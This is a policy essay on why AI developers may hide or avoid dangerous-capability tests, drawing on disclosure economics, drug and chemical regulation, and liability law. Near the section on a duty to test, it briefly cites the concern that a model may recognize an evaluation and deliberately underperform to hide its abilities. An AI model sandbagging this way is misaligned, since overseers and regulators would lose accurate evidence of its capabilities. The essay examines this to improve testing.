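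Disclosing bad results can also provoke a public backlash. After Anthropic described unpleasant behavior by its model Claude Opus 4, Fortune (2025) suggested that the company's openness might make others less forthcoming, to avoid a similar reaction. This was a prediction about misbehavior rather than capability. But if people react more strongly to bad news than to no news, unraveling cannot start.

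Audiences may also fail to notice silence. Levin, Peck and Ye (2005), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, review earlier models in which some buyers assume that a silent firm's product is average. Suppose all developers have tested, but half the audience assumes 50 for any silent developer while the other half reasons correctly. If developers care about the audience's average opinion, the cutoff is 66.7, and a third of them can hide their results. Universal testing would therefore not be enough to make developers disclose bad results unless the audience also kept track of missing reports.

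Some buyers notice a disclosure but cannot understand it. Levin and colleagues describe a model in which this can stop firms from disclosing, even when disclosure is free. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The seller shows the most favorable ones, and a careful buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. Few readers of a long technical report on an AI model are likely to be that careful.

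A firm can have a reason to stay quiet about a danger when some buyers don't know it exists. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) modeled a monopolist whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient, such as asbestos or nicotine. Some buyers know about the ingredient but not how much the product contains, and others have never heard of it. Disclosing a low level reassures the informed buyers but alerts some of the others to a danger they had not considered. The more unaware buyers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, even though disclosure is free. The firm discloses more if it can target people who already know about the danger.

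This suggests that AI developers will be most open about well-known risks. Most buyers have heard that AI can help hackers, so publishing a reassuring test result does a developer little harm. Fewer have heard that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, and a developer could lose more than it gains by telling buyers that its own model rarely does so. It might prefer to brief a few expert customers in private. Similarly, Grossman noted in a footnote that broad disclosure laws seem most useful when a buyer doesn't know what to ask.

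Li and colleagues found that requiring a firm to disclose the full level of harm from its product would help unaware buyers and give the firm the strongest incentive to make the product safer. The requirement could also keep the firm from entering the market, which might leave buyers worse off.

### Competition

Competition can help keep bad results quiet, even though a company with a better product wants buyers to know. Levin and colleagues compared two competing firms with a monopolist that sells both products, and found that the monopolist discloses more when disclosing quality has a cost. If a competing firm improves buyers' opinion of its product, it can raise its price by only a third of the improvement, because its rival cuts its own price in response. The monopolist has no rival, so it keeps more of the gain.

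In Levin and colleagues' model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If disclosure costs 0.1 on the same scale, a competing firm discloses only when its quality is above about 0.61. They considered even this too much disclosure for society as a whole, because much of a firm's gain from disclosing comes at its rival's expense, although consumers would benefit from more.

In two other models that Levin and colleagues cite, more competition instead leads to more disclosure. One of these is about managers who want to raise their company's share price. In a third model they cite, a firm hides its quality even though disclosure is free, because buyers would see that its product was nearly as good as its rival's and the two would have to compete harder on price. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that competition alone will make AI companies disclose bad results. The argument that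 firms disclose too much also applies poorly to AI, because it leaves out what people outside the market could do with a finding.

### Why sellers favor pass/fail tests

So far the developer has only had to decide whether to publish a result it already has. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), the seller also chooses the test. The seller does not know the product's quality and picks a test in private. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, and a seller with a bad result can pretend to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller used only if the seller publishes the outcome.

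Suppose buyers expect the seller to use test A, and will pay $60 if it publishes nothing. If they knew it was using test B, they would pay only $50 when it published nothing, because the results that a seller hides under B are worse. The seller can then gain by secretly using B, since it can publish B's good results and still get $60 when it publishes nothing. Buyers who understand this will not keep expecting A. The only stable choice is the test that leads to the lowest price when the seller publishes nothing, a result that DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle.

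This has a good side, since it leads sellers to choose more accurate tests that fail less often. But accuracy matters to them only near the line between results they would publish and results they would hide. On average, a seller gains nothing by distinguishing an excellent product from a good one, because it would publish both results. Sellers will use a simple pass/fail test if it is cheaper or more likely to produce a usable result.

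They will also make the test too easy to pass. In the 0-to-100 example, if the test gives no usable result half the time, the seller sets it to pass any model with harm below 58.6. The models that pass have an average harm of 29.3, so when a model with a harm of 58 passes, buyers estimate its harm at 29.3. If it had failed, they would have estimated roughly 58. DeMarzo and colleagues judge a test by the squared difference between a product's true value and the market's estimate. By that measure, the best pass mark here is 38.2, much stricter than the seller's 58.6. They conclude that a regulator could make the market better informed by setting a minimum standard.

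Some AI developers report only that a model did not reach a capability threshold. Readers cannot tell whether the model came close or fell far short, so they don't know how much room is left before the next model crosses the threshold, which is what a network defender would most like to know.

The theory explains such reports only in part. It assumes that buyers don't see which test the seller chose when the seller is silent. If they always saw it, the seller would be indifferent between tests. Developers publish their thresholds in advance in their safety frameworks, so the theory applies better to what they choose in private, such as the tasks, the computing budget and the number of attempts. A developer may also leave out details because they would help attackers. And since alarming results can be good publicity, a developer may prefer to publish detailed scores.

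DeMarzo and colleagues also considered sellers who already have some idea of their product's quality. Sellers with good news may choose a harder test to set themselves apart from those with bad news. Similarly, a developer confident that its model is safe could commit to a stricter threshold than its competitors use. If no developer does so, that is weak evidence that none is very confident in its model's safety.

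### Regulators as the audience

In most of these models, a firm loses money by staying silent because buyers bear the harm and pay less for a product they suspect is dangerous. A firm with good news therefore wants to prove it. When the harm falls on outsiders, buyers have little reason to demand a discount from a silent developer, so the developer loses little by saying nothing. Investors care somewhat more, but only about the share of the harm that the developer would have to pay for.

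When the harm falls on outsiders, the audience that matters may therefore be a regulator, which Milgrom's model allows for. A regulator can make silence costly only if it acts on its suspicions. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $100 million. Suppose the regulator requires them for every model unless the developer shows a good test result. A developer with a good result saves $100 million by showing it, so those that stay silent either have not tested or are hiding a bad result, and both must add safeguards. If the regulator instead allows any release until someone proves that the model is dangerous, no developer gains by showing the regulator its results.

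Drug companies already face the stricter rule. Levin and colleagues note that these companies must spend heavily to certify that a new drug is safe and effective, and that much of the money is spent on proving the drug's quality to others rather than on learning about it.

Some AI companies' commitments to governments work more like the permissive rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind aimed to inform the government if a model reached one of the company's critical capability levels and posed a material risk to public safety, but had not committed to publishing its evaluation results. Under such an arrangement, a government will tend to take silence as good news, although a developer would also stay silent if its tests were too weak to detect the capability.

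## How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Mandatory disclosure rules are meant to stop developers from hiding bad results by requiring them to reveal the findings they have. But such a rule may not require testing, so a developer that expects knowledge of a bad result to hurt its interests can comply by not testing. Choosing not to test for this reason is called strategic ignorance.

In the earlier $10 billion example, a perfect test was worth $40 million to a developer that bore 5% of the harm, because the developer would add safeguards if the model proved dangerous. Suppose the developer must now disclose the result, and disclosing a bad one would cost it $500 million in lost customers and delays. With a 10% chance of a bad result, the expected cost of disclosure is $50 million, which lowers the test's value to −$10 million. The developer will not run the test even if it is free.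 If the developer could have kept the result private, it would have tested and added safeguards when necessary, and society would have been $990 million better off on average.

Allowing a developer to stay silent does not have this benefit if the developer bears only 0.5% of the harm, because it would ignore a bad result. The case against mandatory disclosure is therefore strongest for developers that would act on undisclosed findings.

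### The value of a test under each rule

Polinsky and Shavell compared the two rules in a market where each firm makes a different product and does not know how harmful that product is. A firm can pay to find out, and the cost varies from firm to firm. Buyers know the range of possible harm but cannot tell which firms have tested. In the basic version, nobody compensates buyers for harm, so they pay less for a product they think is dangerous. Mandatory disclosure can be enforced because the authorities have at least some chance of discovering that a firm holds a result.

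Under mandatory disclosure, buyers learn whatever the firm learns:

value of a test = average profit when buyers know the harm − profit when buyers expect average harm

Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes only results that make its product look better than silence would:

value of a test = chance of a result worth publishing × average extra profit from publishing it

The test is always worth more to the firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can hide bad news, and buyers suspect it of hiding bad news even if it doesn't test. Mandatory disclosure removes both reasons to test. If buyers trust the rule, they take silence to mean that the firm knows nothing, and they assume average harm.

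In the earlier example, 100 developers have expected harms spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose half of them can test at a cost of 10, the rest would have to pay 60, and a developer's profit falls by one for every point of harm the audience expects from it. Under voluntary disclosure, the developers who can test for 10 do so, and the audience assumes a harm of 58.6 for any developer that stays silent. A developer that tests has a 58.6% chance of a result below 58.6, and publishing that result lowers the audience's estimate of its harm by 29.3 points on average. The test is therefore worth 0.586 × 29.3, or 17.2, which is more than the 10 it costs.

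Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tests will reveal a harm of 50 on average, and one that doesn't test gets an estimate of 50 anyway. The test is therefore worth nothing to developers, and none will pay 10 for it, so the rule eliminates all 50 tests. Under voluntary disclosure, the audience's estimate averages 41.4 for developers that test and 58.6 for those that don't, which makes testing worth 17.2. Each of Polinsky and Shavell's two reasons accounts for half of the lost 17.2, because each estimate is 8.6 points from 50.

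The value of a test to a firm also depends on how many other firms test. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, analyzes a market with the same even spread. On the 0-to-100 scale, its formula makes a test worth 12.5 to a firm when no other firm tests and 50 when all the others do, because silence then looks much worse. If each firm's test costs 30, the market can settle with either every firm testing or none. Golding regarded much of this testing as waste, since in his simplest model it only moves money between firms.

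Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." This can happen when tests are free. Under voluntary disclosure, the audience knows that a silent developer could have tested for nothing and suspects the worst, so every developer tests and publishes. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tested would have to publish the results, so the audience can take silence to mean that the developer did not test, and the developer can skip testing without raising the same suspicion.

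Mandatory disclosure need not make a test worthless to the firm. The example gives a value of zero because it assumes that profit falls in a straight line as believed harm rises, so gains from good news exactly cancel losses from bad news. A real firm can usually sell more of a product that proves safe, so good news raises its profit by more than bad news lowers it. Polinsky and Shavell found that when demand is linear, meaning that each dollar added to the price loses the same number of buyers, the test's private value under mandatory disclosure is exactly half its social value.

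Suppose a product costs nothing to make and buyers value it at anything from $0 to $100, with one buyer for each dollar. It does either no harm or $40 of harm to each buyer, with equal probability. Without a test, buyers subtract the expected harm of $20 from what they will pay, and the firm does best by charging $40 and selling 40 units, for a profit of $1,600. With a test, it earns $2,500 if the product is harmless and $900 if it isn't, an average of $1,700, so the test is worth $100 to the firm. If everyone who valued the product above its expected harm bought it, the test would raise the total benefit from $3,200 to an average of $3,400, so it is worth $200 to society. The firm gets only half of this because it charges everyone the same price, which is less than the product is worth to the buyers who value it most.

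For dangerous AI capabilities, the developer's share of a test's social value is probably less than half. The figure of one half comes from a market where buyers suffer all of the harm themselves and adjust what they pay. In the $10 billion example, outsiders suffer most of the harm, and the developer gets about 4% of the test's social value even before subtracting any cost of disclosure.

### Which rule leaves people better off

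Mandatory disclosure makes firms' test results more useful, but firms may run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell used two invented markets to show that either effect can be larger. In both markets, 90% of buyers value the product at $5 and 10% at $7, and the product causes either $4 or $6 of harm. Half the firms can test for $0.20 per potential buyer and the rest for $1. The markets differ only in the chance that the harm is low.

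| Chance of low harm | Rule | Firms that test | Welfare per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mandatory | Half | $0.79 |
| 80% | Voluntary | Half | $0.70 |
| 25% | Mandatory | None | $0.15 |
| 25% | Voluntary | Half | $0.163 |

When the chance of low harm is 80%, the same firms test under both rules. Voluntary disclosure does worse because firms that discover $6 of harm don't disclose it, and people who value the product at $5 keep buying it.

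If an untested product has a 25% chance of high harm, most buyers avoid it. Under mandatory disclosure, a test would raise a firm's expected profit by $0.175, so no firm pays $0.20 for one. Under voluntary disclosure, a test is worth about $0.218, and half the firms run one. Some of them find low harm and publish the result, so buyers who avoid untested products can safely buy theirs.

Permitting silence has only a small advantage in this second market, and it comes entirely from good news. Withholding bad news does no harm there because the people it would have warned were not going to buy anyway. But a hospital whose network an AI model could attack cannot avoid the danger by declining to buy the model, and it needs the bad news to know how urgently to repair its systems. For dangerous capabilities, the better argument for permitting silence is that a developer may use the finding to add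 safeguards, a possibility that Polinsky and Shavell's economic model leaves out.

They also could not find a simple condition that a government could use to choose the better rule. Their examples prove that mandatory disclosure can backfire, but don't show how often it does.

### Stricter enforcement

How strict a disclosure rule is in practice depends on its enforcement. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a drug company that may test its drug and a public agency that inspects the drug if the company reports nothing. If an inspection reveals that the drug is harmful, the agency also learns whether the company knew, and fines it if it hid the result.

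Fines discourage testing by companies that plan to hide bad results. Inspections can also discourage testing, through what Dahm and colleagues call the confidence effect. When an inspector finds nothing wrong, buyers trust the drug more, even if the company has never tested it, so the company has less to gain from a test of its own.

In one example, a drug has a 40% chance of being safe and two possible customers, one of whom would suffer worse side effects than the other. The company's test is free and is conclusive 60% of the time.

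| Chance that inspectors detect a harmful drug | Fine | What the company does | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | Tests, hides bad results | 480 |
| 9% | 5,000 | Tests, reports all results | 439 |
| 34% | 990 | Tests, reports all results | 505 |
| 63% | 300 | Does not test | 451 |

At 9%, the company becomes honest, but the inspections are a waste of money because neither customer would have bought the drug without a good result. At 34%, the less vulnerable customer will buy unless someone finds a problem, and the company still tests in the hope of winning the other. At 63%, both customers will buy an untested drug, so the company can only lose by testing, even though the test is free.

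Tolerating some concealment can even be the best policy. Dahm and colleagues added a second market, overseen by the same inspectors, where a company still concealed its bad results under the policy with a 34% detection rate. Total welfare in the two markets was 1,227. Raising the detection rate to 36% and the fine to 1,000 ended the concealment, but it also ended testing in the second market, and total welfare fell to 933.

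These numbers come from a model built to show what can go wrong, and most of the examples that Dahm and colleagues explored favored enforcement. Their results also suggest that relying on large penalties rather than frequent inspections can limit the damage. More frequent inspections can discourage testing, but raising a penalty that is already large enough to make every company honest does not, because nobody pays it.

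A government institute that tests AI models could have a similar effect on confidence. If it examined a model and reported nothing alarming, customers would worry less and the developer would have less reason to pay for more tests. This drop in testing would matter most if the institute's tests were narrower than the ones they replaced.

### Testing in public and in private

A developer that has started testing must also decide when to stop. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies a company that can keep running free tests on a product until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. Both want the product withdrawn if it is certain to be dangerous, but the company accepts more risk than the regulator does. The paper compares tests that the regulator can watch with tests that the company runs in private and can choose not to disclose.

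In a simple example with invented numbers, ten of every 100 similar models are dangerous. One more test would prove that five of those ten are dangerous, give a weak warning about 20 models that include the other five, and clear the remaining 75. The regulator will withdraw any model with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, but the developer thinks withdrawal is justified only above 60%.

If the regulator can watch the test, 25 models are withdrawn as a result. The developer is willing to withdraw the five that are proven dangerous, but not the 20 with weak warnings, 15 of which are harmless. It therefore does better by not running the test, and all ten dangerous models stay in use. If the developer can test in private, it runs the test, withdraws the five, and doesn't disclose the warnings. To the regulator, each of the remaining 95 models then has about a 5% chance of being dangerous,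 so it leaves them in use. Both the developer and the regulator prefer this outcome to no test.

Now suppose the developer's limit is 30% instead of 60%. The developer still disagrees with the regulator about the 20 models with warnings, where the chance of danger is 25%, but not by much. It would run the test even if the results were public, because removing the five proven dangers is worth more to it than keeping those 20 models. Public testing then removes all ten dangerous models, while private testing would remove only five. This matches Herresthal's main result that, when the regulator starts out willing to keep the product, private testing helps both sides if they disagree a lot and hurts the regulator if they disagree a little.

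When the disagreement is large, the regulator does best if it has some chance of seeing the results but is not certain to see them. In the example with a 60% limit, the developer would keep testing as long as that chance was below about 29%. A regulator could in principle commit to auditing a random share of test records, but to choose the share it would need to know the developer's attitude to risk.

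The argument fails if the developer does not care about safety at all, because it would have no reason to look for dangers in private. It applies best to a developer that would hold back a model it was sure could cause a catastrophe, but would release one with an ambiguous score. Under a strict disclosure rule, such a developer may stop testing after the first mildly worrying result, when another round of elicitation would be most useful.

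### A duty to test

Governments could counter this by requiring testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how firms acquire information, it should make them disclose it, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do that. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous.

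A duty to test can lead firms to improve their products, as well as bring back the missing results. In one of Golding's examples, a better production process would raise average quality by 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale and cost 1.6 points per unit. Firms don't adopt it because buyers would not notice the improvement. A test that costs 20.3 points and works three times in four is also not worth buying voluntarily. If the government requires the test, firms improve the process, and society gains about 3 points after all costs. If the test cost 25 points, the requirement would make society slightly worse off. By analogy, a developer that knew it had to publish a hacking score might take more care over what its model learned in training.

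A legal requirement to test works only if the test is rigorous. The developer in the earlier example would expect to lose $10 million by running a perfect test, because of the cost of disclosing a bad result. If the law requires a test but lets the developer decide how thorough to make it, the developer could choose one that catches only 20% of dangerous models. That would cut its expected loss to $2 million, but it would also cut the test's value to society from $990 million to $198 million. DeMarzo and colleagues found that sellers who choose their own tests tend to pick easy pass/fail ones, so a regulator would also need to set the pass mark.

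Writing the test into a rule is difficult when models improve quickly. A rule written in early 2026 around AISI's older range, The Last Ones, would have been out of date by November, when GPT-6.2 Astra solved the much harder Zero Energy. Keeping the test current as models improve would repeatedly take something like the five months of work that AISI put into the newer range.

Effort is even harder to judge, though a regulator could require a minimum amount of computation and number of attempts, inspect the full record of the runs, and have its own staff repeat some of them. Even a diligent test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that every evaluation relies on the assumption that a model's behavior in the test is informative about its behavior in use, and that a model may deliberately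 underperform to hide what it can do.

A regulator that cannot do these things may receive paperwork that contains no real findings. Dahm and colleagues note that a duty to search has its own enforcement problem, and they suggest studying rules that penalize both hiding results and failing to look for them.

### Evidence from medicines

Medicine offers unusually good evidence on hidden results because US drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to win approval for a new drug. Researchers can compare the FDA's files with what journals published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) does this for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, and compares them with 12 older ones that Turner and other researchers had examined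 in 2008.

The 2008 study covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly worked better than a placebo, and companies published all but one of these. Companies never published 22 of the other 36 trials, and they published several of the rest in a form that made them look positive. Only 11% of these 36 trials were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's conclusion. This selective reporting made every drug look better than it was. Effects in the FDA's data were 10% to 41% smaller than in the published data, depending on the drug, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

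Two reforms followed the older trials. From 2005, researchers faced new requirements to register trials publicly. A 2007 law required sponsors to post the results of many trials on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. One of the scandals behind the law involved Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of these dangers earlier.

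| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Exaggeration of the drug's effect in journals | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last row gives the gap between journals and FDA files in standard deviations of patients' scores. For the newer drugs, the effect was 0.24 in the FDA files and 0.29 in the journals. Reporting had clearly improved, but the 47% is a rough figure because it is based on only 15 negative trials, all for one type of drug. Six of the 15 were never published in a journal. Five of those six tested vilazodone, and none of the six has a registry number in the study's list. This suggests that registration helped, although the study cannot separate its effect from that of the 2007 law or of changing attitudes.

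The antidepressant data show no sign that companies tested less once they had less freedom to hide results. The newer drugs had 7.5 trials each on average, against about six for the older ones, and more than three times as many patients per drug. But companies needed these trials to get approval, so they could not have skipped them to avoid disclosing the results. Several of the newer trials also began before the 2007 law. The data support combining compulsory testing with disclosure, but provide little evidence about the effect of disclosure rules alone.

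Compliance with the law is incomplete. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* reports that only six of 44 sampled trials that finished between 2002 and 2006 had posted results online. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of trials likely to fall under the law still had no results posted, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The samples differ, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough estimate of the improvement. The FDA had written to more than 2,200 sponsors about more than 3,000 trials, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026). It can seek fines of $10,000 a day or more but has rarely done so. In October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues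 noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The law also doesn't cover most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, including the earliest-stage drug trials and studies that only observe patients, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. A company could get unwelcome results from an exempt study and not have to post them.

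Studies after approval come closer to testing the theory, because a company already selling a drug has less to gain from more research. Herresthal cites earlier evidence that companies often failed to carry out such studies when the FDA asked for them, as do Dahm and colleagues. More recently, however, companies completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them, and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026). A duty to test can evidently work when the regulator assigns a particular study to a particular company and can check whether it is finished, though a finished study may still not be good enough to find a rare side effect.

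### Evidence from chemicals

American chemical law has relied much more on disclosure alone. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that obtains information suggesting that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. But the law did not require companies to test every chemical, and a company introducing a new one only had to submit the safety data it already had. The EPA could order tests, but for decades it first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial, which is hard to do without data.

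By 1991, the EPA suspected that companies had not reported many studies they should have, so it offered them an audit program. Companies that searched their files and handed over what they found would pay a fixed penalty for each late study, capped at $1 million per company. Without the program, they risked penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. More than 100 companies joined and turned in more than 10,000 studies.

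The response shows how badly the duty to disclose had worked for 15 years. It is also evidence against the theory's most extreme prediction, since companies had plainly not stopped testing. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason, because a company that expects to get away with not reporting can run tests without much fear of having to disclose the results. The audit could not count the tests that companies had decided not to run, which leave no record. Capping the penalty was a sensible way to recover old results, but a company that expected another amnesty would have less reason to report promptly.

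The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law rewarded manufacturers for not knowing whether their products were dangerous. A safety study could bring regulation, bad publicity and lawsuits, while a company with no studies left its critics to prove the danger, often at great expense. Wagner's argument concerns liability as much as disclosure, so it does not show the effect of a disclosure duty alone. But it fits Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which a firm with a duty to disclose has little to fear from staying silent if it has no information.

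### Applying the evidence to AI

A rule that AI developers must report any dangerous capability they discover would resemble the chemical law more than the drug law. It would probably do the most good for tests that developers already run for other reasons. The leading companies test for hacking and weapons-related abilities partly because their own safety frameworks call for it, and outsiders would notice if they stopped. A duty to disclose should lead developers to report more findings from these tests without greatly reducing how much they test.

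The risk of reduced testing is greater for tests that nobody expects. A developer can drop a study of an unfamiliar danger, or cut short a long elicitation effort after an ambiguous score, and outsiders will probably never know. These tests may be the most informative, since less is known about the dangers they cover.

AI tests are also much easier to hide than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial takes months or years, and hundreds of patients and their doctors know that it happened. A few employees can test an AI model on the company's own computers in an afternoon, and may not write up what they see. The FDA struggles to collect results even from trials that appear in a public register. An AI regulator with no register would have trouble proving that a developer had a finding to disclose, and the developer could make this harder by keeping its tests informal.

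AI regulators could require developers to complete a specified evaluation before releasing a model, as drug regulators require trials before a new drug is sold. If regulators could also reject weak evaluations, developers would lose money by staying ignorant of what their models can do. This requirement would delay releases, including those of harmless models, and regulators would need enough skilled testers to recognize a weak evaluation.

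## How liability and safety commitments change the decision to test

A developer may prefer not to test for dangerous capabilities even if it never has to publish the results. If a test revealed a danger, victims' lawyers could use the result to show that the developer knew about it, and the developer's own safety framework could require it to delay the model or pay for safeguards. A developer that hasn't tested avoids these consequences, at least for a while.

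### A test worth less than nothing

In the earlier $10 billion example, a developer that bore 0.5% of the harm had an expected loss of $5 million if it didn't test. If it had to add safeguards after a bad result, testing carried a 10% chance of costing it $100 million, or $10 million on average. The test was therefore worth −$5 million to the developer and $990 million to society.

For a developer in this position:

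value of the test = chance that the model is dangerous × (developer's share of the harm − cost of safeguards)

The test has negative value to the developer whenever the safeguards cost more than the developer's share of the harm. If the chance of danger doubles to 20%, the test's value to society also doubles, but the test is worth −$10 million to the developer. The developer therefore has the most reason to avoid testing the models it thinks are most likely to be dangerous.

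A developer that must pay for all the harm, and can afford to, has no such reason to avoid testing. It would add safeguards even without testing, so the test is worth $90 million to both the developer and society, and nobody needs to order the developer to test.

### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Polinsky and Shavell worked out how each rule affects testing when the victims are the company's own customers.

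With strict liability, customers know they will be compensated for harm, so they don't care how dangerous the product is, and it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. The firm still has a reason to test, because it will pay for the harm and can set its price accordingly. In the earlier market, where buyers valued a product at anything from $0 to $100 and it did either no harm or $40 of harm, a liable firm would charge $50 if it learned that the product was harmless and $70 if it learned that it was harmful. Even a secret bad result therefore affects what people buy, because it raises the price. The test is again worth $100 to the firm and $200 to society.

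Polinsky and Shavell argue that if customers can protect themselves, a liable firm will want to disclose even bad news about its product, because it pays for accidents that a warning would have prevented. By analogy, a developer that had to compensate hospitals for break-ins that used its model would want to warn them what the model could do.

A negligence rule works less well in this analysis. Courts set the standard at the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. Every firm meets the standard because that is cheaper than paying damages, so no firm is liable. Customers bear the remaining harm, and a duty to disclose can discourage testing just as it does without liability.

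Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a firm chooses its precautions before it learns how harmful the product is. AI developers often add safeguards after testing, so a court may judge their care partly by what the tests showed. A negligence rule can therefore penalize a developer for what it learned by testing.

Strict liability gives good results only if the company pays in full. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), explains why AI developers often wouldn't. A person whose bank password was stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Judges sometimes limit damages for enormous losses, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer has $500 million in assets and its victims have a one-in-ten chance of proving their case, it expects to pay $50 million of a $10 billion loss, or 0.5%. Even strict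 liability could therefore leave it unwilling to test.

Whether the victims are customers or outsiders matters a great deal under negligence but less under strict liability, provided the outsiders can collect damages. Under negligence, a developer that has done enough to satisfy a court has little financial reason to look for further dangers to outsiders, because they, unlike customers, can't respond to a risk by paying less for the product.

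### What a company knew or should have known

American developers are subject to tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect most claims to be based on negligence. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives, but rarely add new activities to this category. Some states also have fairly strict liability rules for defective products, though courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical object.

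A company is usually not liable for injuries that it could not have foreseen. Public warnings about AI misuse, including the companies' own, make it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen an attack. An internal evaluation makes it harder still, because it concerns the particular model and shows what the developer knew before release. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, warns that opponents in a lawsuit may look for such evidence, especially if the company can't show that it acted on what it found. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

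Juries can also punish a company with punitive damages, which can exceed the victim's loss. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had revealed the weakness. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the case as an example of internal communication about risks hurting a company in court. They also quote published legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company.

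Ignorance protects a company less if courts consider what it should have known as well as what it knew. Suppose victims can always prove who caused the harm. If courts penalize only known dangers, the developer with $500 million in assets would pay nothing by not testing. If it tests, it has a 10% chance of having to buy $100 million of safeguards, so the test is worth −$10 million to it. If courts also treat failing to test as negligence, the developer expects to lose $50 million by not testing, and the test is worth $40 million.

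Courts often decide what a company should have done by looking at what others in its industry do. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that failing to follow industry standards is strong evidence of negligence. Skipping a hacking evaluation that every major competitor runs would therefore be legally risky. *Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), argues that voluntary standards, such as NIST's risk management framework, may already carry legal weight for the same reason.

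This gives companies a reason to keep the common standard low, but following that standard is not a complete defense. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. By that reasoning, a developer could be negligent for skipping a $50 million test worth $990 million to society, even if no competitor ran one. But a judge or jury would have to estimate what the skipped test would have found, which is much harder than pricing a radio. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the expert witnesses who could help often have close ties to the companies.

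The industry may soon write more of its own standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If its standards specify how to test for dangerous capabilities, a developer that does less would be easier to sue. The standards would do little about dangers that the companies overlooked or preferred to leave out.

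### Keeping test records out of court

Companies can try to protect test results with attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. Eichen and colleagues think privilege would probably cover red teaming done at a lawyer's direction to check compliance with particular laws, though no court had ruled on it when they wrote. They suggest running tests done for legal advice separately from ordinary business tests, as the retailer Target did when investigating a data breach. A court accepted that the investigation for Target's lawyers was privileged.

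Legal privilege suits dangerous-capability evaluations poorly, because their main purpose is usually to decide whether and how to release a model rather than to get legal advice. Privilege also covers only communications, so opposing lawyers can still question employees about what the model could do. JD Supra reports that courts in cybersecurity cases have increasingly ordered companies to hand over investigators' reports that appeared to serve business purposes or that many people had seen.

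Trying to secure legal privilege can make a finding less useful. Eichen and colleagues advise companies to show the results to as few employees as possible, and say it is safest to give regulators and the public nothing, or only a brief, high-level account. Sharing even a summary with a regulator could expose the rest to a court. As a result, a security team elsewhere in the company, or an outside organization such as a hospital, might never hear about the finding. Luminos sells software called *Legal Privilege Manager* to help companies "assert privilege over documentation about your AI risks."

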